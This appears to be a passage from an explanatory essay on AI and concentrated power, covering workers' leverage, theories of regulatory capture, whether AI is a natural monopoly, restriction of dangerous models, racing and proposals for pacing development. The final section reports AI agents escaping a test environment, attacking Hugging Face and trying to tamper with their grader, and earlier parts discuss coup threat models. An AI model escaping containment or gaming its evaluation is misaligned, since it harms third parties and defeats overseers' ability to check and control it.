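Even unrest every year would no longer persuade this elite to concede, because it now loses little by holding out. The loss of wages does not explain the change. It gives the poor far more reason to rebel than before, since a revolt that destroyed half of the economy would now raise a poor person's income from 2 to 22. Unrest might be more dangerous than ever in a country that automated its offices and factories but still relied on human soldiers and police. The slow route therefore depends on some of the same machines as the coup.

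Carvalho expects AI to make dissent easier to suppress. He cites Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it. He also suggests, more speculatively, that virtual worlds could distract people from politics.

Great wealth might make an elite generous, but the elite would decide how much to give and when to stop. If output grew to a hundred times its original level, the rich could give every poor person an income of 12 for less than half a percent of their own. They might well do so, since even the reduced cost of unrest would be higher. A 20% tax set by voters, by contrast, would still cost them 18%. Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people comfortable, but they doubt that any arrangement in which people have no power would last.

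### What the labour share misses

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is an imperfect measure of citizens' bargaining power. It measures what workers are paid, which can be very different from what they could stop by refusing to work. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, but this doesn't show that bargaining power has been equally steady.

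In a country that produces $4 billion of output a day, 2,000 power-grid operators might each earn $400 a day, or $800,000 together, which is 0.02% of output. If they walk out and half the economy stops, the country loses $2 billion a day, 2,500 times their pay. Automation elsewhere could cut labour's share of income from 60% to 5% without reducing the operators' leverage, provided that nobody else could run the grid.

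Workers can also lose leverage while the labour share stays the same. If the labour share were still 60% but an AI system could take over the grid within an hour, a walkout would cost about $83 million in total. The operators would have lost most of their leverage before any of them had lost a job or any pay. Estimating leverage therefore requires knowing how much output a strike would stop and how long the employer would need to replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures alongside the labour share, including AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend unsupervised. These would show how far AI had already taken over, but not how quickly an employer could replace people who are still at work.

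A few indispensable workers would not necessarily protect everyone else. The government in this example could spend 0.2% of output to pay the operators ten times their wages, and the operators might use their leverage only for themselves. Leverage could also move to the companies that supply AI. Carvalho warns that these companies could withdraw their systems from a country or firm that displeased them, which would be the equivalent of calling a national strike.

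### Votes, rival owners, new jobs and shared wealth

Most rich countries have already extended the vote, and the theory of why elites grant it does not show that they can take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assumed in 2000 that elites could not, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. Citizens could vote to tax AI profits while employers and armies still need them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, dropped the assumption. They argued that redistribution under democracy gives elites a reason to stage a coup, and that very unequal societies are less likely to stay democratic. Elections could also continue but matter less, either because the rich buy real control of a formally democratic state or, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because politicians come to rely on AI for advice and for drafting and interpreting laws. Even so,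 Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse, so their argument is a reason for voters to act early rather than to consider their votes worthless.

Owners of capital also disagree with one another, whereas the 2000 model treats the rich as a single player. A rival explanation of how the vote spread is that competing factions of the elite brought in new voters to gain supporters. If so, automation would leave that motive intact. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that such competition played a part, but think the threat of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They found the American evidence more mixed, which matters because many leading AI companies are American.

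Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite, though he fears AI could give the elite a common interest in doing without elections. When companies compete for votes on a new law, they have to offer the public something. But rivalry can also hurt citizens, because companies that compete on cost have a reason to replace their workers sooner.

New kinds of work may appear, as they have after every earlier wave of automation, and Carvalho acknowledges that none of those waves ended in mass unemployment. But he argues that machines took over mainly physical tasks, and people moved to work that needed more thought. If AI outperforms people at thinking too, he thinks they may have nowhere left to move. In *Power and Progress* (2023), however, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to create a workless future. Carvalho deliberately explores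 what would happen if AI went further than they expected.

Rising wages would not show that citizens will keep their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified scenario, based on work by Korinek and Suh (2024), in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. New jobs would also have to give workers some leverage. A rich household might pay well for a human musician instead of a machine, but a musicians' strike would not stop the economy.

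People could live from capital instead of wages. Many workers already own shares through their pensions, and a public fund could give every citizen a stake in AI companies. This would greatly reduce poverty but do less for bargaining power, because pension savers have a claim on a company's profits while a fund manager usually votes their shares. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, is mainly concerned that society will have less incentive to care about people at all, rather than with inequality between people.

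Ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's (2025) argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Small shareholders would start from a much weaker position and would depend on courts and police to enforce their claims. Citizens who relied on a public fund would depend on the government even more directly, since a government that no longer needed them could reduce their payments or attach conditions. They would be safer if they owned their shares outright and could vote them, and safer still if changing the fund's rules required the consent of people the government could not dismiss.

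## The case that incumbents take over the institutions meant to check them

A vote, a regulator or a public fund can stop protecting citizens without being abolished. Incumbents (firms, officials or groups that already hold a strong position) may learn to influence a new institution and then to profit from it. Four theories explain how this can happen even without bribery. They concern the advantage small groups have in lobbying, the bargains reformers make to win support, the ways elites replace formal power they have lost, and the help sincere campaigners unintentionally give to business.

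### Why three firms can beat 300 million people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, and that large groups fail more often than small ones. Suppose a rule would cost 300 million people $10 each and give three firms $1 billion each. The public's total loss would equal the firms' total gain, $3 billion. Well-informed voters would overwhelmingly reject the rule in a referendum.

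But few people will be well informed. Someone who spends an evening studying the rule and writing to a legislator has $10 at stake. If the letter raises the chance of defeating the rule by one in a million, it is worth a thousandth of a cent to its writer. A firm that spends $20 million and raises the rule's chances by five percentage points can expect to gain $50 million.

The public could fund a $30 million campaign against the rule if each person gave ten cents. If that cut the rule's chances by 50 percentage points, each person would be $5 better off on average. But people who kept their ten cents would benefit just as much, so everyone has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The three firms have it too, but it hardly matters to them, because a firm that paid for an equally effective $30 million campaign alone could expect to gain $500 million. If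 3,000 firms shared the prize, each could expect only $500,000, and none would pay for the campaign alone.

A rule can pass even when its costs far exceed its benefits. If the three firms gained only $100 million each, the country would lose $2.7 billion overall, but one firm could still expect $50 million from a $30 million campaign.

The economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to government in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). ProMarket (2022) recounts that he and Claire Friedland had already studied electricity companies and found no evidence that regulation lowered consumer prices. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out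 that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it became the best-known source of the idea.

Stigler described regulation as something industries get from political parties in exchange for votes, donations and help at elections. Voters choose one representative for hundreds of issues. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries gains ten determined opponents, while the many people who benefit from each refusal barely notice it.

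Industries usually prefer protection from new rivals over a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share. Stigler estimated that limits on oil imports cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed any new national carriers since its creation in 1938.

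Industries do not always win, because customers who are few and well organised can fight back. Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock were slower to license vets, whose main customers are livestock owners. He also thought it pointless to scold regulators for favouring an industry, which he compared to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. Reformers would instead have to change who supports regulators politically and how regulators are rewarded.

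### What the Tennessee Valley Authority gave up

In Stigler's account, an industry seeks to influence the government. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes a reforming agency that itself sought out powerful allies and let them change what it did.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal corporation, founded in 1933 to build dams, supply cheap electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Its three directors disagreed about how to proceed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*, the chairman, Arthur Morgan, hoped to build a model society and disdained political dealing. David Lilienthal cared most about public electricity and wanted to accommodate local interests. He and the third director, Harcourt Morgan, agreed that the TVA would run its farm programmes with the region's land-grant colleges (public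 universities with a mission to teach agriculture), under Harcourt Morgan's control. For five years the two repeatedly outvoted the chairman.

Selznick called this way of absorbing possible opponents co-optation, a term that Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, found in wide use outside sociology. Selznick distinguished two forms:

- In formal co-optation, outsiders receive visible positions and some of the work, but little power. The TVA set up local farmers' associations to help distribute and test its fertiliser. They made the programme look democratic and spread responsibility for it, while others made the main decisions.
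- In informal co-optation, outsiders who are strong enough to do damage receive real influence over policy. Neither side advertises this, since doing so would make the organisation look less independent. The colleges, their advisers in each county and the farm lobby allied with them had this kind of influence over the TVA.

The TVA made large concessions to its agricultural allies. It had intended to keep broad belts of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, for conservation and recreation, but bought much less after they objected. It helped to keep the federal Soil Conservation Service out of the valley and gave little support to the Farm Security Administration, which served tenants and other poor farmers. The county advisers worked mostly with better-off landowners, and black farmers and colleges received little. In return, the TVA's allies defended it in Washington, and its electricity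 programme survived.

The bargain may have been a good one for the TVA. Selznick studied only that organisation and could not show what would have happened if it had refused. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) reinterprets the TVA's early history as one of conflict and domination. The make-up of the board gives that reading some support. Harcourt Morgan, one of the directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant college, so the local farm establishment had a seat on the board from the start. Its influence may have come more from one faction on the board defeating another than from the agency adapting to its surroundings.

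Selznick's theory helps explain how capture can begin with an institution's allies. An AI regulator that lacked engineers, or needed the companies' consent to examine their models, might narrow its ambitions to keep their cooperation, without the companies having to ask.

### How elites buy back power

Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier work explained why a frightened elite might give citizens the vote. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) examines what the elite does after that. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed this paper among the theoretical work of that year's Nobel laureates in economics.

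Their model has a small elite and a much larger number of citizens. The elite might be landowners who want laws that hold down wages, whereas citizens want a competitive labour market. Every year the stronger side chooses the economic rules for that year and the political system for the next. The elite gets its strength by spending money, for example on lobbying, bribery, the control of parties or armed gangs. Citizens get theirs from how well they happen to organise that year and, in a democracy, from the formal power that comes with the vote. They could spend money too, but each has so little to gain that, as in Olson's theory, none of them does. The elite wins the year if

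*φ* × *S* ≥ *ω* + *η*

where *S* is the elite's total spending, *φ* is the power that each unit of money buys, *ω* is the strength of the citizens' organisation that year, and *η* is the advantage that democracy gives them. Under elite rule *η* is zero.

For example, suppose ten rich families can buy power for $1 million a unit. Under elite rule, each spends $20 million. A reform then introduces democracy, which is worth 50 units of power to the citizens, and each family raises its spending to $25 million.

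| | Elite rule | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by each family | $20 million | $25 million |
| Power the elite buys | 200 | 250 |
| Citizens' advantage from democracy | 0 | 50 |
| Strength citizens need from organising to win | More than 200 | More than 200 |

The citizens get the economic rules they want exactly as often as before, because the families spend just enough more to cancel the reform. Each family keeps spending until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit. The prize, cheap labour this year and control of the political system next year, is worth the same to them under either system, so they stop at the same odds. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The extra spending leaves the elite poorer.

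The elite can fully cancel the effects of democracy only under simplifying assumptions, especially that money buys as much power in a democracy as under elite rule. If money buys less, the elite recovers only part of what it lost, and democracy helps the citizens.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, an elite that wins the contest for power also abolishes democracy. They then assume that a political system is harder to overthrow than economic rules are to change. The elite can then win enough power to set wages but too little to end elections, so democracy may survive for years with economic rules that favour the elite, which they call captured democracy. Under certain further assumptions, the elite gets the economic rules it wants more often in a democracy than under elite rule, because the hope of ending democracy gives it an extra reason to spend. Citizens may still prefer democracy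 for the public services it provides.

The size of the elite matters for the same reason the number of firms does in Olson's theory. If ten families share a prize of $1 billion, each has $100 million at stake. If a thousand families share it, each has only $1 million at stake and will spend much less to win it. In the basic model, a smaller elite dominates politics more often, which would make three AI companies more dangerous than thirty. But Acemoglu and Robinson note that under more general assumptions, a larger elite could dominate either more or less often, because it also has more members to contribute.

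There are two ways to escape elite capture, and they work best together. One is to give citizens a formal advantage so large that the elite stops trying to cancel it. A moderate increase in that advantage can backfire because it makes democracy worse for the elite, which then fights harder. Beyond a certain point, though, the elite's first dollar of spending gives it no chance of winning, and democracy can become permanent. Even then, the outcome may depend on what people expect.

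The other way is to change the economy or the rules of politics along with the distribution of votes. Reformers can make money and violence less effective, or reduce what the elite gains from control. After the American Civil War, formerly enslaved men in the South got the vote, but landowners kept their plantations and many means of controlling politics. They used intimidation, lynching and limits on workers' movement to keep wages low, and more effective reforms came almost a century later. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, by contrast, strengthened Parliament and also abolished trading monopolies and other privileges, so the old elite had fewer privileges to defend and less power to defend them.

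These cases illustrate the model but do not prove it. Acemoglu and Robinson report that some studies find democracies choose different economic policies from dictatorships, while others find no systematic difference. They also identify a pattern their model cannot explain. In some countries, including Bolivia and Mexico, reform replaced the old elite with a new one that adopted the old elite's worst practices. People who break up an AI company's power could likewise adopt the company's worst practices, even if they had no connection with it.

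### When sincere campaigners help business

Many people want rules for AI because they fear harm, and they would gain nothing financially from the rules. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how such people can help an industry without meaning to. His example was laws in parts of the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other, and a politician could please both while mentioning only the Baptists in public.

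The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" argument to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. On this view, large developers would be the bootleggers, profiting from licences or tests that smaller rivals could not afford. A test costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

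Yandle's theory cannot show that the Baptists are wrong, because a rule can protect the public and favour large firms at once. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts this, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and its costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. People may reasonably accept some loss of competition in exchange for safer drugs and banks.

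Opponents of regulation can also play the Baptists' part. Someone who sincerely believes that rules would slow medical research, or let China overtake the United States, gives useful arguments to a company that only wants to avoid inspection. Officials could find out whether a company supports a rule for its safety benefits or for the burden on its rivals by offering a version that protects the public equally well but exempts small developers or pays for their tests. A company that supports the rule for safety should have little objection to this version.

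Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, *analysis in AI & Society*, Metcalf expects powerful incumbents to exploit these rules for economic or political advantage and describes the harms and injustices that could follow.

The older theories suggest several reasons to take this case seriously. A few companies have large stakes in AI, while each member of the public has a small and uncertain one. Regulators may need the companies' staff and data to understand what they are regulating. Safety rules often aim to prevent events that have never happened, so a useless rule may look as successful as a good one for years. These rules also have many sincere advocates, whose support can make a rule look disinterested.

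Other features of AI make rules that favour the largest developers less likely. Rival technology companies, publishers and businesses that buy AI would oppose such rules, and many of them are rich and well organised. Small firms can also do surprisingly well in politics. Stigler found that when the US government limited oil imports, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Capture also need not produce strict rules. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) worried mainly about weak, missing or lopsided ones. Metcalf's argument is therefore a good reason to examine who gains from a safety rule, but it doesn't show that having no rule would be free of industry influence.

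### What it takes to prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss complained that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. Carpenter set out three things that an accuser should show:

1. A definition of the public interest in the case, specific enough for others to dispute.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
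3. Deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused the shift.

In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways on short journeys. Stigler found that states set lower limits where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so had more to fear from trucks. They set higher limits where more farmers owned trucks or the roads were better. Together, these three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

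The link with railway distances fits the theory of capture, but the link with road quality is also what we would expect if officials were trying to protect roads. Neither correlation shows what the railways did. Texas and Louisiana provide stronger evidence. Both limited trucks serving two or more railway stations to 7,000 pounds of cargo, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Protecting roads wouldn't explain the difference, since competing with a train doesn't make a truck more damaging. Stigler considered the railways' involvement in such cases beyond dispute, but Carpenter's third requirement calls for evidence of what they did to obtain the limits.

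*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, found 249 instances of capture patterns in 100 articles, but a pattern of influence does not prove that a policy changed.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. Abolishing a regulator makes sense if capture is strong, but if it is weak, the public would lose the remaining benefit, and reformers would do better to repair the agency. Critics who call for deregulation as soon as they find industry influence haven't established which kind of capture they are dealing with.

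### Cases in which capture failed

Regulators sometimes resist the companies they oversee. In 1960 an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety, although the company repeatedly pressed her to approve it. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and Congress tightened drug law in 1962. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argued that the FDA's reputation for protecting the public became a source of power over the companies it regulated. But the FDA's requirements also favour large firms, so an institution can resist pressure from a company and still give it an advantage.

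Capture can be reversed. Only seven years after Stigler used the Civil Aeronautics Board as an example, Congress passed a law to remove the board's control over routes and fares. The board closed at the end of 1984. Its critics had an unusually clear comparison, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its authority and charged much less. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the difference in hearings in 1975, and the economist Alfred Kahn began to loosen the rules after becoming the board's chairman in 1977. In 1980 Congress also opened trucking to more competition, despite opposition from the main trucking association and the drivers' union.

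Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) stressed the influence of ideas and political leadership in these reforms. Millions of travellers did not have to organise, because politicians saw an advantage in acting for them. This is a serious problem for any theory in which small groups nearly always win. The airline case also suggests that capture is harder to defend when people can see an alternative. If every AI developer followed the same captured rules, there would be no developer under different rules to compare them with.

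### Can the theory explain everything?

Peltzman replied in 1989 that the economic theory could account for much of this deregulation. Airlines that could not compete on price had competed on meals and frequent flights until most of the extra profit was gone, so they had less reason to defend regulation. He admitted that trucking fitted the theory less well, because regulation there was still lucrative.

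His reply may be correct, but it illustrates a common objection, that the theory can explain any outcome. If regulation survives, the industry must have wanted it, and if regulation ends, it must have stopped being profitable for the industry. Strict AI rules can be read as a barrier against start-ups, weak rules as a victory for lobbyists, and a company's opposition to a bill as a bargaining tactic. Stigler invited the objection by writing that the same theory explained both regulation that helps an industry and regulation that harms it. A critique in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in his article, beginning with overclaiming.

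Stigler did make testable predictions, but several failed. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members and more of them lived in large cities, where they could organise more easily. He tested both factors for 11 occupations. Nine of the 22 results were statistically significant and in the expected direction. The rest were not significant, and Stigler said the findings were not robust, which he blamed partly on crude data. The captured-democracy model has a related weakness, since nobody can directly measure how much power a dollar buys or how large an advantage the vote gives. Someone who chooses those numbers after the event can make the model fit either a captured democracy or a secure one.

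A claim that AI companies have captured a law is most convincing when the person making it has said in advance what would count against it. Suppose someone predicts that large developers will use a testing law to exclude small rivals. If the final law exempts the small firms, puts most of the cost on the large developers that lobbied against it, and makes them disclose failures they would rather hide, the prediction was wrong. The person who made it should not then claim, without evidence, that the large developers had secretly wanted the law all along.

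## The cases that concentration will not last, or is worth its price

Some writers think the fears about concentrated power are exaggerated, because competition will keep AI cheap and widely available, or because citizens will have powerful AI too. Others see more danger in spreading AI too widely, and would accept some concentration to keep the most dangerous systems under control. The two groups disagree with each other as much as with the people who worry about concentration. For example, a law that helped new developers catch up with the leaders would please the first group but alarm the second.

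### Why AI may not be a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two could. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, the condition is

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

however the two firms divide the output. Products that are expensive to set up and cheap to supply often meet it. A second railway between two towns would need its own track, even if the first had room for every passenger, and a price war could leave neither company able to pay for its track.

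AI looks similar, because training a model is expensive but using it to answer a question is cheap. Vipra and Korinek observed in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies. Popularity might also help the leader, since users supply data that can improve the model and so attract more users.

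Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion to answer its users' questions, and more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. One firm could meet that demand for $6 billion. Two firms that each trained a model and served half the users would spend $7 billion in total, so one firm is still cheaper. But $13 billion would cover the costs of as many as eight firms splitting the users, though competition would lower prices and leave room for fewer. If training cost $5 billion, the same revenue would support only one firm.

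Latecomers can also train a model for much less than the leader paid. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, which would cut a $100 million bill to $12.5 million in two years. Extra computing power also brings diminishing gains, so a rival with far less money can come close to the leader. Several companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these models would have led the field six months earlier. A leader can therefore charge monopoly prices only for what those models cannot yet do.

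Goldstein and Salib think users' data now matters little. Developers improve their models mainly by having them attempt hard problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. This depends more on engineers who can devise good problems than on millions of customers. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the research behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Barnett (2026) also finds real competition in the wider AI industry, and little reason for antitrust action so far.

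But the training figures leave out research and failed experiments. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure omits these as well as DeepSeek's, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's method. But they also say the leading companies lose money because they invest so heavily in research and growth. If a company has to keep spending on research to stay near the front, that spending is a fixed cost too, and the market can support fewer firms than training costs alone suggest. Their argument also covers only AI models, and they accept that the markets for advanced chips and chipmaking machines look substantially more concentrated.

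Low prices would not necessarily prevent concentrated power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue. Competition limits each company's profit to 1% of its revenue, or $100 billion, and most of the gains go to everyone else. Yet Goldstein and Salib still call these companies "immensely powerful". A company that cannot raise its prices may still run a ministry's analysis or an army's software. LPE Project's *antimonopoly and artificial intelligence* also points to political and national security dangers that monopolies and oligopolies pose apart from their prices.

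Someone plotting a coup needs a lead in AI only for as long as the coup takes, so a six-month lead could be enough even if it hardly matters to customers. Competition may keep prices low, but it will keep power spread out only if rivals stay close behind the leader when it matters most and governments can change suppliers quickly.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI research, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices. A hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs has to deal with safety rules, legal liability and the habits of its staff,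 however good the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people's jobs to shift towards directing and checking AI, which would leave people in control.

A follow-up guide later that year explained that "normal" did not mean harmless or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with forecasters who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future.

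Rapid progress in AI since 2025 does not refute this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly claim that institutions adopt new technology slowly. That claim is much stronger for hospitals than for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as training ends. Forethought's account of how a company leader might seize power starts with that step. Security agencies could also move quickly if a few officials had the authority and money to order it. Slow adoption protects against a coup only if AI companies and security agencies are slow to adopt AI too.

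### AI as an aid to self-government

If change does come slowly, citizens will have time to respond, and AI could help them. Andy Hall, who tested whether AI models would assist authoritarian projects, makes this case in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet credited the printing press with making information widely available and so opening the way to modern democracy. Hall thinks AI could do the same for analysis, by explaining policies to voters and helping governments notice problems. Each citizen could also have an AI delegate that follows council meetings, claims benefits, comments on proposed rules and monitors elected representatives.

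This would weaken one of the advantages small groups have in Olson's theory, but not remove the free-rider problem. Even if a delegate could study a rule and draft a letter for one cent, that would be a thousand times what the letter was worth to its writer in the earlier example. Cheap delegates would mostly help people who already want to take part, and companies would have delegates too and far more money to spend on them.

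The technology also still needs much improvement. Free Systems found that AI models in Japan advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models had access to much of the party's website but few articles from established newspapers. Small changes in wording reversed an AI adviser's recommendations on shareholder votes. When Hall asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing else.

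Hall believes that researchers can solve these problems. Ownership may be harder to solve, because the company that supplies a delegate can change the delegate's behaviour at any time. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told a delegate to file a complaint against that company. He wants delegates to owe their users something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that reveal any breach. The hopeful case requires that citizens control their delegates and that the delegates help the scattered public more than they help already organised groups.

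### The case for keeping dangerous AI in few hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason for restricting some technologies. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, and Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from common materials.

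Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will eventually produce a weapon that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Police cannot watch everyone, governments cannot reliably act together, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use the weapon. He considered constant surveillance of everyone as one remedy, but acknowledged that it could help a tyrant.

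Suppose that one person in ten million would misuse such a weapon. If a billion people had it, about 100 would misuse it. If only 50,000 had it, the chance that any of them would is about 0.5%. But those 50,000 might work for a single organisation, which could use its monopoly to seize power permanently. If the chance of that were 1% each year, it would be about 40% over 50 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but people who favour restricting AI are often worried about misuse by individuals, while people who fear concentration are often worried about the organisation seizing power.

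Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, regards his company's model Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI can now threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He thinks biological dangers may follow soon. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanger (2026) accepts that limiting access may have been responsible, but objects that one private company made such an important decision alone.

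Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for example by helping defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers do. They argue that restrictions are brittle because knowledge leaks, and that dependence on a few suppliers makes any single failure more damaging. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, argues that the Soviet spies in the United States in the McCarthy period and the terrorists the National Security Agency was pursuing before Edward Snowden's disclosures were real threats, but that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it.

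Withholding a model also delays wider access only until rivals reproduce it. If Goldstein and Salib are right about latecomers, that may take about six months, unless governments stop the latecomers too. Supporters of restriction therefore need to show that defenders can use the delay well, or that governments can lengthen it without acquiring powers more dangerous than the technology.

### Racing, and proposals for a single project

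Competition can also make developers less careful. For example, two companies competing for $100 billion of business might each have to decide whether to spend three months on safety tests. If they make the same choice, each gets $50 billion. If only one skips the tests, it gets $70 billion and the other gets $30 billion. Each company gains $20 billion by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and get the same $50 billion they would have got if both had tested. If each untested model has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected cost to the public is $100 billion.

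*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about one another's progress can also make the teams less careful, which complicates the common advice that developers should be more open.

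A single project would end this race among its members. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. A national project like this puts one government ahead. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had proposed an international version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It could succeed only if rival governments joined it and enforced the ban on development elsewhere.

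In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects into one, mainly because this would remove rivals who could have inspected one another's systems. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies but might prompt China to speed up. It could improve security, but it would also be an obvious target for spies. People can reject a single project and still support non-proliferation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned that an American Manhattan Project could provoke other countries to sabotage it, but favoured keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists.

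Fewer developers are easier to supervise, since a government can place inspectors in three companies but could hardly do so in 3,000. But as Olson's theory implies, three companies can also organise against their inspectors more easily. A single project would have no private rivals to outspend, but its head would control the best AI in the country, the position Forethought fears most. Its supporters have to explain who could stop that person, and why a project founded to beat a foreign rival would slow down when its own safety tests went badly.

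### Pacing the frontier, and the antitrust exemption

Developers could also remain separate and slow down together. Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that he did so mainly because AI was speeding up AI development and because about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI in July. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

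Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company and that companies in democracies coordinate safety standards and limits on development. The United States would then seek an understanding with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him the same day. Nautilus noted that the voluntary accord the White House announced later that month did not include pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since called for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

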